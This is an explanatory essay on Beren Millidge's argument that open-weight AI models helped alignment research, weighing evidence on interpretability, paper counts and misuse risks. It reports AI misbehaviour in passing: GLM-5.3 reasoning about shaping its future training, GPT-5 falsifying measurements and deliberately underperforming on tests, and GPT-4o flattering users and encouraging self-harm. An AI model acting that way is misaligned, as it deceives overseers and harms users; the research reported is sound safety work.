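# Beren Millidge's "Open source AI has been vital for alignment": the argument, the evidence and the objections

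## What the essay argues

"Open source AI has been vital for alignment" is an essay that the AI researcher Beren Millidge published on a personal blog on 5 November 2023. Millidge argues that almost every powerful AI model that companies had released for anyone to download had probably done more good than harm, because people outside the big companies had used these models to learn how to understand and control AI. Many people in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, believed that such releases made a catastrophe more likely.

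Millidge came to the question from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. After a doctorate at Edinburgh and a postdoc at Oxford, Millidge led research at the alignment company Conjecture from September 2022 to May 2023, mostly on the internals of language models, according to Millidge's CV. Millidge then spent two months as a cofounder of Apollo Research, a safety lab, before cofounding Zyphra in July 2023, and is still Zyphra's chief scientist.

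That job gives Millidge an interest in open release. Millidge's own biography calls Zyphra "an open superintelligence company". In 2026 Zyphra released its model ZAYA1-8B for anyone to download under a free licence, and Millidge co-wrote the announcement, *ZAYA1-8B* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues). Millidge does not mention Zyphra in the essay. The interest matters most for the several claims that Millidge supports only with a personal estimate.

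### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and knows how to put them together can run the model and do what they want with it, as Daniel Filan (2023) explains in a footnote to *If a little is good, is more better?* An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. This is mostly what Millidge means by "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people send the model inputs and receive its outputs through a website or an application programming interface (API). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard for AI developers, distinguishes "black box" access, which lets people send queries and read replies, from full access through release of the weights.

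Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model internally separates true statements from false ones. With the weights, the researcher can run the model on a few thousand statements and record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can add the pattern it found to the activations during a new run and see whether the model's answers change. The researcher can also fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour) and repeat the analysis.

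Through an ordinary API, the same researcher can ask the model whether each statement is true and read the reply, but can't see the activations or gradients. Gradients measure how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a shared service for studying large open-weight models, and gives the lack of such access in commercial APIs as a main reason for building it.

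### The argument in early November 2023

The *Open Source AI* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, lists three posts from the three days before Millidge's essay. On 2 November the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, checked every citation on biological weapons in a policy paper that warned against publishing highly capable models. 1a3orn found no good evidence in any of them, and complained that the most-cited experiment had no comparison group using web searches. Commenters replied that the policy paper had not called existing models too risky. On 3 November Sam Marks (2023), in *Thoughts on open source AI*, described a vague default view among safety-minded people that open release of powerful systems "seems dangerous and should probably be banned". Marks preferred a rule under which developers look for new harms and release the model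 once society has defences against them. Marks endorsed the post only about 50%, but thought the release of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, had been good for alignment research. A day later Filan pointed out that an activity can be harmless when a few people do it and disastrous when millions do.

### Five premises

Millidge does not number the steps of the argument. It needs five.

1. Alignment will come from hands-on empirical work more than from a theoretical breakthrough. Millidge expects progress from people who tinker with real models and improve them bit by bit, and points to the record so far. That record includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, and the probing and editing of activations. It also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning that pushes a model towards the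 answers people rate highly. Researchers developed all of these by working directly on models. Whether the same methods will hold for much more capable systems is another matter, and here Millidge offers little beyond the remark that a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, looks like a useful miniature of a future general AI.

2. Such work needs weights. Interpretability requires a view of the internals almost by definition. Most techniques for controlling a model either change its weights through fine-tuning or change its activations while it runs. Someone who has only inputs and outputs, Millidge thinks, can do almost nothing to align a model.

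3. Most of the people able to do the work are outside the large labs, and their projects are less alike. Millidge guesses that even the largest labs have no more than about 50 people each in interpretability and alignment, so a few hundred in total. Universities and hobbyists together supply "orders of magnitude" more. This is a count of people who could do the work, and Millidge gives no figure for those who do, though the essay does include an estimate that outsiders had produced "probably the majority" of the relevant research. Lab researchers may well achieve more per head, Millidge grants, and labs can exploit a good idea faster once someone has found it. But labs organise research in big teams and watch each other closely, so they tend to try the same things.

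A calculation shows why that could matter. If twenty projects each have an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty are versions of a single idea that either works or does not, the probability is still 5%. In practice, both labs and graduate students fall between these extremes, and Millidge claims only that the students' projects are closer to independent.

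4. Withholding weights therefore slows alignment more than capabilities. Millidge takes up the worry that open models draw more people into machine learning and make their work easier, which speeds up AI in general. There is something in this, the essay concedes, but capabilities research has other supports. Companies have a direct financial reason to train larger models. Much of the work consists of gathering data or testing designs, for which published papers and the know-how of employees will do. And a firm that wants to build a product on AI can usually manage with an API. Alignment research has weaker commercial backing and needs deeper access, so a ban on open release would hit it harder. Millidge calls such a ban "a unilateral disarmament of alignment".

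5. The models of 2023 could do harm through misuse but could not cause extinction. Millidge accepts that language models can help with scams, propaganda and crime. These are larger versions of old threats, in Millidge's view, and existing laws and regulators will deal with them tolerably well. The danger to humanity as a whole lies in "coherent agency from misaligned agents": a population of AI systems that pursue their own ends against human interests, without significant human oversight. Millidge judged that essentially no system in existence in 2023 fitted that description, because current models were easy to control and did not act as agents.

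The conclusion follows from comparing three effects of releasing a model's weights. A release lowers the chance of catastrophe through the alignment research it makes possible. It raises that chance by speeding up capabilities, and also directly, through what people do with the model or what the model does itself. The release helps if the first effect is larger than the other two combined. The first is large if outsiders do much of the useful alignment work and need weights to do it. The second is small beside it if capabilities research can get by without open weights. The third is close to zero if no current model could cause extinction. Millidge puts no numbers on any of the three, and explicitly leaves out opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the same effort might have achieved.

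Premise 2, the claim that alignment work needs model weights, matters most to the argument because both A and the gap between A and C depend on it. If outsiders could do the same research through an API, their number and variety would be no reason to publish the weights, and a ban would no longer hurt alignment more than capabilities.

The work requires access to a model's internals, but downloading the weights is only one way to get it. *Structured access* (2022) had already proposed that developers keep their models in the cloud and let approved outside researchers run interpretability analyses there. Such a service would weaken the case for publishing weights, but not Millidge's case for outside research. It would also cost developers money to build, and academic labs might not be able to afford one for their own models. The premise is a fair description of what most outsiders could use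 in 2023, but it is too strong as a claim about what alignment research always requires.

### A ban in 2019

To show how much open models helped alignment, Millidge imagines that someone banned the open release of large models in 2019. The last big open language model would then be BERT, which Google released in 2018. There would be no open version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which writes text by predicting the next word. There would also be no Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, and no Llama, the family of language models that Meta began releasing in early 2023.

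Some alignment research would survive in this world. Millidge notes that a surprising amount of interpretability research used BERT, especially work with probes. Researchers could still study the internals of image-recognition networks, as Chris Olah did in early work on circuits in an Inception model. Somebody could try RLHF on BERT. The labs would also continue their own research on models that only their staff could inspect.

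The losses without open models would be heavier. Almost all the recent interpretability work on large language models would be missing, since researchers did it on open models, above all GPT-2 and Llama. Smaller groups would not have contributed to sparse coding, a method that breaks a model's activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. (Millidge's CV lists a 2022 post with Sharkey and Braun on sparse autoencoders, the small networks that do this.) Researchers would probably not have found that the internal representations of language models have a regular geometry, or that they are easy to manipulate. Eight months of public experiments with RLHF would not have happened either. Millidge writes that almost only the big labs used such methods before Llama. Afterwards amateurs produced many RLHF-trained models with "silly names", and several notable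 improvements in technique came from outside the labs.

Millidge's list of what researchers had done with open models is useful, and readers can now check how typical the examples are against later studies. The list is weaker evidence of what would have happened without open models, because Millidge assumes that nothing would have replaced them. Under a ban, universities might have pressed the labs for access to closed models or pooled their money to train small ones. The labs might also have made some of the same discoveries later.

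The examples also support some releases better than others. Much of the interpretability research that would have been lost without open models needed only GPT-2, a weak model even by the standards of 2023. If GPT-2 was enough, the release of Llama added less for alignment than the number of examples suggests. Millidge doubts that GPT-2 would suffice in general but grants that someone could argue it would. Millidge even suspects that, if everyone could coordinate, the best course would have been to pause at around the level of GPT-3 until researchers had learned most of what they could from such models, and then to advance slowly. Millidge blames the labs' rapid scaling for the lack of such a pause, since open developers had not gone far beyond that level.

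### The limits Millidge set

Millidge opens with a note on epistemic status, which tells readers how firmly the writer holds a view. The opinion had been "slowly shifting" into place over 2023, and it depended on the situation staying roughly as it was, with open models behind those of the leading labs by "a significant margin". Marks roughly estimated the margin that same week, saying Llama 2 was a little worse than GPT-3.5, which had come out twenty months earlier. The essay ends more cautiously than it begins, with Millidge claiming that open release is not always strongly positive for alignment, and that the case against it is weaker than the alignment community tends to assume.

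Millidge names two situations in which open release would have become net negative:

1. Open models push the capabilities frontier directly and outcompete the models of the leading labs. The frontier here is the level of the strongest models that exist at the time. Open developers would then be breaking new ground, whereas in 2023 they were filling in ground that closed labs had already explored.

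2. Open developers release code for capable agents that can escape their human users and survive independently on the internet. Millidge expects that the labs would by then have even more capable agents, perhaps under much firmer control. The risks of further open release would be "extremely obvious", and somebody should control them directly.

The first of these is much harder to meet than the condition in the opening note. An open model that trailed the best closed one by a few weeks would have eliminated the significant margin without outcompeting anybody. In a third passage, which falls between the two, Millidge says that open source becomes dangerous if it approaches the frontier while large overhangs exist, meaning capabilities that a model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. Because so many people use and modify it, an open model could then improve much faster than its closed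 rivals, even from behind. Millidge does not say how close is too close, or which of the three passages takes precedence when they conflict.

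## Does alignment research depend on open weights?

Two of the essay's premises are that alignment work needs a model's weights and that most of the people able to do it are outside the large labs. Millidge supported them in 2023 with examples and personal estimates. Since then, several groups have counted papers, and there are three more years of findings from open and closed models. The evidence supports weaker versions of both premises.

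### What the methods need

A probe only has to read activations. If it can tell true statements from false ones, that layer contains the information, but the model may not be using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems: probes detect correlations, which may have nothing to do with what causes the model's answer.

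To find a cause, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect. Activation addition is a simple way to do this. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude ones, and averages the activations at one layer for each set. The difference between the averages is a vector v. In a new run, the researcher replaces that layer's activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the later layers compute from the altered value. If v captures politeness, the output becomes more polite. *NNsight and NDIF* includes a smaller intervention, in which turning up three neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model write "lie" instead of "truth".

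Sparse coding starts from the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The researcher records h over a large body of text, then trains a sparse autoencoder to turn each h into a list of features f and to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂f

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. As a result, most entries of f end up at zero, and the rest are often easier to name. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained such a network on Llama-3-8B in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, labelled its features automatically, and changed the model's answers by turning features up or down.

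All of this needs access to a model's internals, so the premise is right about the methods Millidge had in mind. That doesn't show how much of alignment research uses such methods.

### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

An early success came from studying the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, do this in stages. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers confirmed this by swapping in activations from other sentences and watching the answer change.

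EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 specifically for this kind of research. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on public text in the same order. EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints for each model, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that researchers can see when an internal structure appears and whether it appears sooner in larger models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used small Pythia models for sparse coding in September 2023. A few weeks later, Anthropic (2023) published its own version of the technique in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Millidge's remark about smaller players was therefore fair, though he was not quite disinterested, because Lee Sharkey, his collaborator on the 2022 post, was one of Cunningham's co-authors.

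Of the 2026 findings, the one in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) depends most clearly on access to weights. The researchers measured activations in 23 open-weight models to see whether the models sort actions into moral categories as people do. Most did not. In 18 of the 23, the internal representations of care and harm were more alike than opposed. The researchers then trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 human judgements. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of fine-tuning that pushes a model towards preferred answers. The other was their own method, which adjusts the activations, without regard to the answers, so that actions people judge alike have similar representations.

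On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, their method cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 26% to 15%. Training on scrambled labels produced about a fifth of that reduction, so some of it had little to do with morality. DPO raised the success rate to about 38%, even though it taught the model to give better moral judgements when asked. OpenAI's fine-tuning API has offered DPO, so an outsider with only that kind of access could have run the training that made the model easier to attack, but not the training that made it safer.

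In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than the field had believed, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the older pessimism came from the image network Inception, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis.

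The debate has moved quickly because the models are open. On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. Its figures on how few neurons a model needs at a time all came from one open model. Eighteen days later, a pseudonymous writer, inneratom-ai (2026), reported the same measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, and the results were more complicated. Neither study needed a developer's permission. This is very close to the tinkering that Millidge described, although it is too early to say how it will affect safety.

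The other well-known finding of that month fits the premise less well. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, were reading transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests at Apollo Research. They noticed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions would shape later training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. (In the transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took its developers to want.)

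The discovery required the model's written reasoning, which an API can return. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and they want people to look for it over the course of training. Explaining the habit may therefore require more than the finished model's weights, which don't contain that history. Publishing the history would involve releasing checkpoints saved during training, as Pythia did on a far smaller scale.

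### Counting the papers

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) took a more systematic approach in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. Working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they reviewed 557 frequently cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the ways researchers used the models into eight categories.

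| Use | Share of the 258 open-model papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining internals | 27% | In a very limited form |
| Compressing a model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

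All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used prompting, and the other eight closed-model papers fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Miller and colleagues had to search for those eight separately.

These figures show what people do with weights once they have them, not how often research needs weights, because the larger sample included only research that needed them. The sample also covers research in general, and of the five uses that are impossible without weights, compression and hardware testing have little to do with alignment. Alignment research relies much more on fine-tuning and examining internals, where the difference between open and closed models is less clear. Some of the "other modifications" are relevant to alignment. In one of the papers, researchers in Singapore located layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered for safety and edited them to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed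 to get around a model's refusals.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. It sorts them by kind of evidence. A finding is interventional if researchers deliberately changed something in the model and recorded the effect, correlational if they measured and compared quantities without changing anything, and observational if they described a pattern without measuring it against a reference. Most findings were correlational for both open and closed models. Most of the interventional and observational findings came from open models.

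That is what one would expect from the methods, but access alone does not produce causal research, since many researchers who had the weights still measured correlations. The extraction also covered only the roughly 15% of papers that looked most relevant, mostly from 2025, and nobody checked whether the papers' methods were sound.

Many scientists use open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 scientific papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, an open-weight family appeared in 44% of papers that used a single family of models, and in 87% of those that used several. Many of these researchers may have chosen an open model because it was cheap or good at Chinese, so the figures are better evidence that open models are convenient than that research depends on them.

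The best figures on the premise about people come from a 2026 count of papers accepted since 2019 at three large conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of these and led 42. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even with no overlap, the three labs would account for only about 10% of the safety papers. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which hardly changes the result.

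So Millidge's guess that outsiders do "probably the majority" of the work holds comfortably for conference papers, but is harder to judge for alignment research as a whole. The count leaves out most preprints and blog posts, where labs publish much of their safety work, and the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS came too late to be included. It also gives every paper equal weight, regardless of its influence. Outside and lab research also overlap a good deal, because lab researchers often mentor and co-author projects that other organisations lead.

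Millidge's further claim, that outsiders try a wider range of ideas, is untested. The topics of the conference papers give it little support. Interpretability and alignment training account for 48% of the papers. Only nine papers concern control, which aims to limit the damage from a model that may be misaligned, and only five concern models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw. But two papers on the same topic can pursue different ideas, so the topic counts are weak evidence either way.

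### What researchers can do without the weights

Labs do important alignment research on models that outsiders can't download. Anthropic followed its 2023 work on a small model by extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in 2024. OpenAI has observed how a model changed during reinforcement learning. By the end of that training, the model's reasoning about the test and its grading was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it treated the task as an evaluation. Højmark and Newman lacked this sort of evidence for GLM-5.3. Even after a lab releases a model's final weights, it keeps an advantage in studying how training produces a bad habit.

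Outsiders can also learn a lot from a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release and reported, in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, that the model sometimes falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. It also broke explicit promises and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities. Such tests can show that a model deceives people, but they may not reveal what inside the model causes it to do so.

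Millidge wrote that "almost nothing can be done to align a model" through an API. That was already too strong in November 2023, because OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. In an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, using this service to fine-tune the model on a handful of hostile examples weakened its refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of more than 50,000 examples also weakened them. Researchers thus learned through an API that customers can damage a model's safety training by accident, which anyone who sells fine-tuning needs to know.

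But this access was limited. In June 2025, OpenAI's service normally accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, offered three training methods and a few settings, and returned only summary measures of how training was going. OpenAI had changed the terms twice during Miller and colleagues' study, once halving the data limit. A researcher who relies on such a service can lose the method halfway through a project, or be left with an experiment that nobody can repeat because the company has withdrawn the model. Millidge's claim would have been accurate if it had said that researchers can do much less this way, and only on the company's terms.

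Remote access to internals could close much of the gap. *NNsight and NDIF* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models running on its own computers. A researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code, and the software turns it into a list of operations to perform inside the model. The service runs them and returns only the results requested. In the developers' tests, this was faster than loading the model on a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Several people can use one copy at once without interfering with each other's work.

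NDIF does not offer GPT-4 or Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic have not supplied them. NDIF's developers say that a company could adopt their design and still keep its weights secret, and Anthropic has long had an internal system, Garçon, that lets its own staff inspect and alter models remotely. The obstacle therefore looks more commercial than technical. Miller and colleagues note that companies limit access to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Until enough companies allow this kind of access, most outsiders will still depend on open weights to study models' internals.

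### Whether GPT-2 is enough

Even if researchers need weights, they may not need the weights of strong models. Millidge raised this objection and doubted it. Up to 2024, researchers mostly studied weak models, even when stronger ones were available to download. The NDIF team took 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models from a review of interpretability research and noted the largest model in each. The median published open model was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times the size by 2024. Of the papers since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

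The survey suggests that, at least in interpretability research, the largest releases went mostly unused in those years. Small models may have been good enough. The NDIF team instead blames cost and engineering, because a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to load. Both explanations may be true, and the survey can't show how much each contributed.

Whether a small model is enough depends on the question. Sparse coding worked on tiny models before anyone tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet. Li and colleagues found much the same weakness in moral categories in models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a small model would have been a decent guide in that case. Other results change with size. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict text almost as well as before. From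 the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A researcher who had only the smallest model would have misjudged how much there is to explain in the largest.

Old models can also mislead for reasons other than size. If Cammarata is right, much of the field believed for years that neurons in general were hard to interpret because of design faults in Inception. And Højmark and Newman could not have made their observations on GPT-2, since it does not reason at length about its own training. On balance, the objection holds for a good part of interpretability but not for alignment as a whole.

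### The value of the next release

Most of this evidence concerns the total value of open models, but a developer has to decide whether to release one more. The value of that release to alignment researchers is what they can learn with the new model that they couldn't learn from existing open models alone. This can be small even when open models as a whole are enormously valuable. GPT-2 mattered so much partly because researchers had few similar models to study. Another model of about the same size and design as a dozen others that are already open adds much less.

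A much stronger model may add more, if it does things that no earlier open model did. GLM-5.3 is a good test of this. Its release led to a notable safety finding, but researchers could probably have made that finding through an API that returned the model's full reasoning. The release also had drawbacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, reports getting past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

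A new model may still prove useful for alignment research even if little of that research has used it yet. By September 2024, more than five years after GPT-2 first appeared, Miller and colleagues found 1,163 papers that named it in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. Researchers also move to newer models. By Dunivin's count, Llama's share of papers comparing several model families fell from 59% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the share for Alibaba's Qwen rose to 62%.

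But the models they move to are rarely the largest. The four models that Li and colleagues retrained had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest that inneratom-ai used had 35 billion. Both studies would have been possible if a developer had published only the smaller models in a new family. Cammarata's work on models with trillions of parameters would have needed the large ones, or a service like NDIF to run them.

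## The objections: misuse, irreversible release and faster capabilities

Millidge thought open release did little harm, because it sped up capabilities research only slightly and the models of 2023 could not cause extinction. Critics dispute both points. They also object to open release itself, because nobody can undo it.

### No way to recall a model

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn checked, says that open release has no "undo" function. If a published model has a dangerous flaw, its developer can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, and people who exploit the flaw have good reason not to. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, and users with enough skill can remove its safeguards.

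Like Millidge, Seger and colleagues thought that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far. They objected only to releasing some highly capable models that they expected soon, at least until society had better defences. They disagreed with Millidge mainly about how much warning there would be. He expected the risks to be "extremely obvious" by the time they mattered. Seger and colleagues advised developers to assume that the next generation might be dangerous, because people had often discovered what a model could do only after its release.

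They proposed several alternatives, including staged release, controlled access for researchers and auditors, and more public say in the decision. Meta's first Llama model shows how one kind of controlled access can fail. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, and within a week someone had leaked them to the public. The public experiments that Millidge credits to Llama therefore began with a leak. An accidental open release is much less likely when a service keeps the weights on its own computers, as NDIF does.

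*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released a few months later, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites can still take a model down. This deters many casual users, but not a determined one who can find another copy.

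The best reply is that the harm from permanent release depends on how dangerous the model is. If the model is harmless, permanence is an advantage, because researchers can still repeat an experiment years later. Developers can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards.

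The results of filtering vary, though. In some experiments that Casper and colleagues review, it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering seems to work better for whole technical fields than for simple habits such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer who relies on filtering still has to judge correctly before release whether it has worked.

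### The evidence on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case for Millidge's view that existing laws and regulators can deal with misuse, because one successful attack could kill millions of people before the attacker could be prosecuted.

In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn set two conditions for evidence of such a risk. It should show that the model supplies information people can't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle. If almost all the difficulty lies in obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, even perfect instruction would help little. In the most-cited experiment, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. There was no web-search group for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show that the first condition was met. A later experiment with Llama 2 also lacked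 such a group. Its researchers accepted that it didn't show that the open models of the time made bioterrorism easier for non-experts, but they stood by their warning about future models.

1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023. Researchers have since run several experiments with proper comparison groups. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, and the research institute RAND ran a planning exercise. Neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

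In the most informative trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

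With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. The people with AI did get further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

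AI makes a much bigger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts who took a test on solving problems in virology experiments. Models therefore meet 1a3orn's first condition for some kinds of knowledge. The second is still in doubt, because the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill remains a large obstacle for beginners. Automation may reduce that obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot.

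Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about people who already had some training. But American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people with the skill seem to want to use it this way, though this is weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people gained the ability.

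In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Some of these safeguards filter what goes into and comes out of the developer's own service, so they don't apply when somebody runs a published model at home. The biological evidence counts most against open release because, even if closed and open models contain the same information, only a closed model's developer can watch for dangerous requests and cut off the person making them.

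### Risk compared with what?

Developers of open models reply that each release adds little marginal risk, meaning extra danger compared with what people can already get. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that publishing a coding model was unlikely to increase the risk of biological or chemical catastrophe. The company Reflection went further and ran a small trial before releasing its model Beam. Participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already open.

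The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small trial with no statistically significant result and one large outlier. Every participant also had to rely on a model, a fault 1a3orn had complained about three years earlier. Comparing the groups could therefore show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, but not whether either was more helpful than a web search.

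Comparing each release with the last also misses how small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution modest, yet the total risk ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). Although marginal risk is still the right measure of what one developer's decision changes, it is a poor measure of whether the policy as a whole is safe.

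### Can ordinary law cope?

Millidge's confidence about biological weapons depends on regulation that was not in place. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would block one route to a weapon regardless of what a model had told the customer. Transformer reported that no American law required this screening in February 2026. An earlier executive order would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders, but the next administration rescinded it and then missed its deadline for a replacement.

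Cyberattacks fit Millidge's view better, because companies and police have long dealt with them and defenders can use AI too. The leading open models were also some way behind the top US models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, against their average of 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But a criminal may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose provider can close the account.

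Some of the worst harm so far has involved images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models of the same type as Stable Diffusion have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Nobody can withdraw these tools, even though people who make the material can be prosecuted. This harm doesn't threaten extinction, so it doesn't refute Millidge's fifth premise. But it weakens the essay's broader conclusion that almost every release had been good for humanity, because Millidge reaches that conclusion by comparing effects on the risk of catastrophe and leaves out lesser harms.

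### A hundred thousand deaths a year

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the biological risk much more seriously than Millidge had but still declined to oppose release. Greenblatt estimated that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster on the scale of Covid, which killed around 30 million people.

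Greenblatt estimated that this chance would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching the full estimate requires either a rise about three times as large or some weight on worse pandemics. Greenblatt called the figure quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. The cost would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

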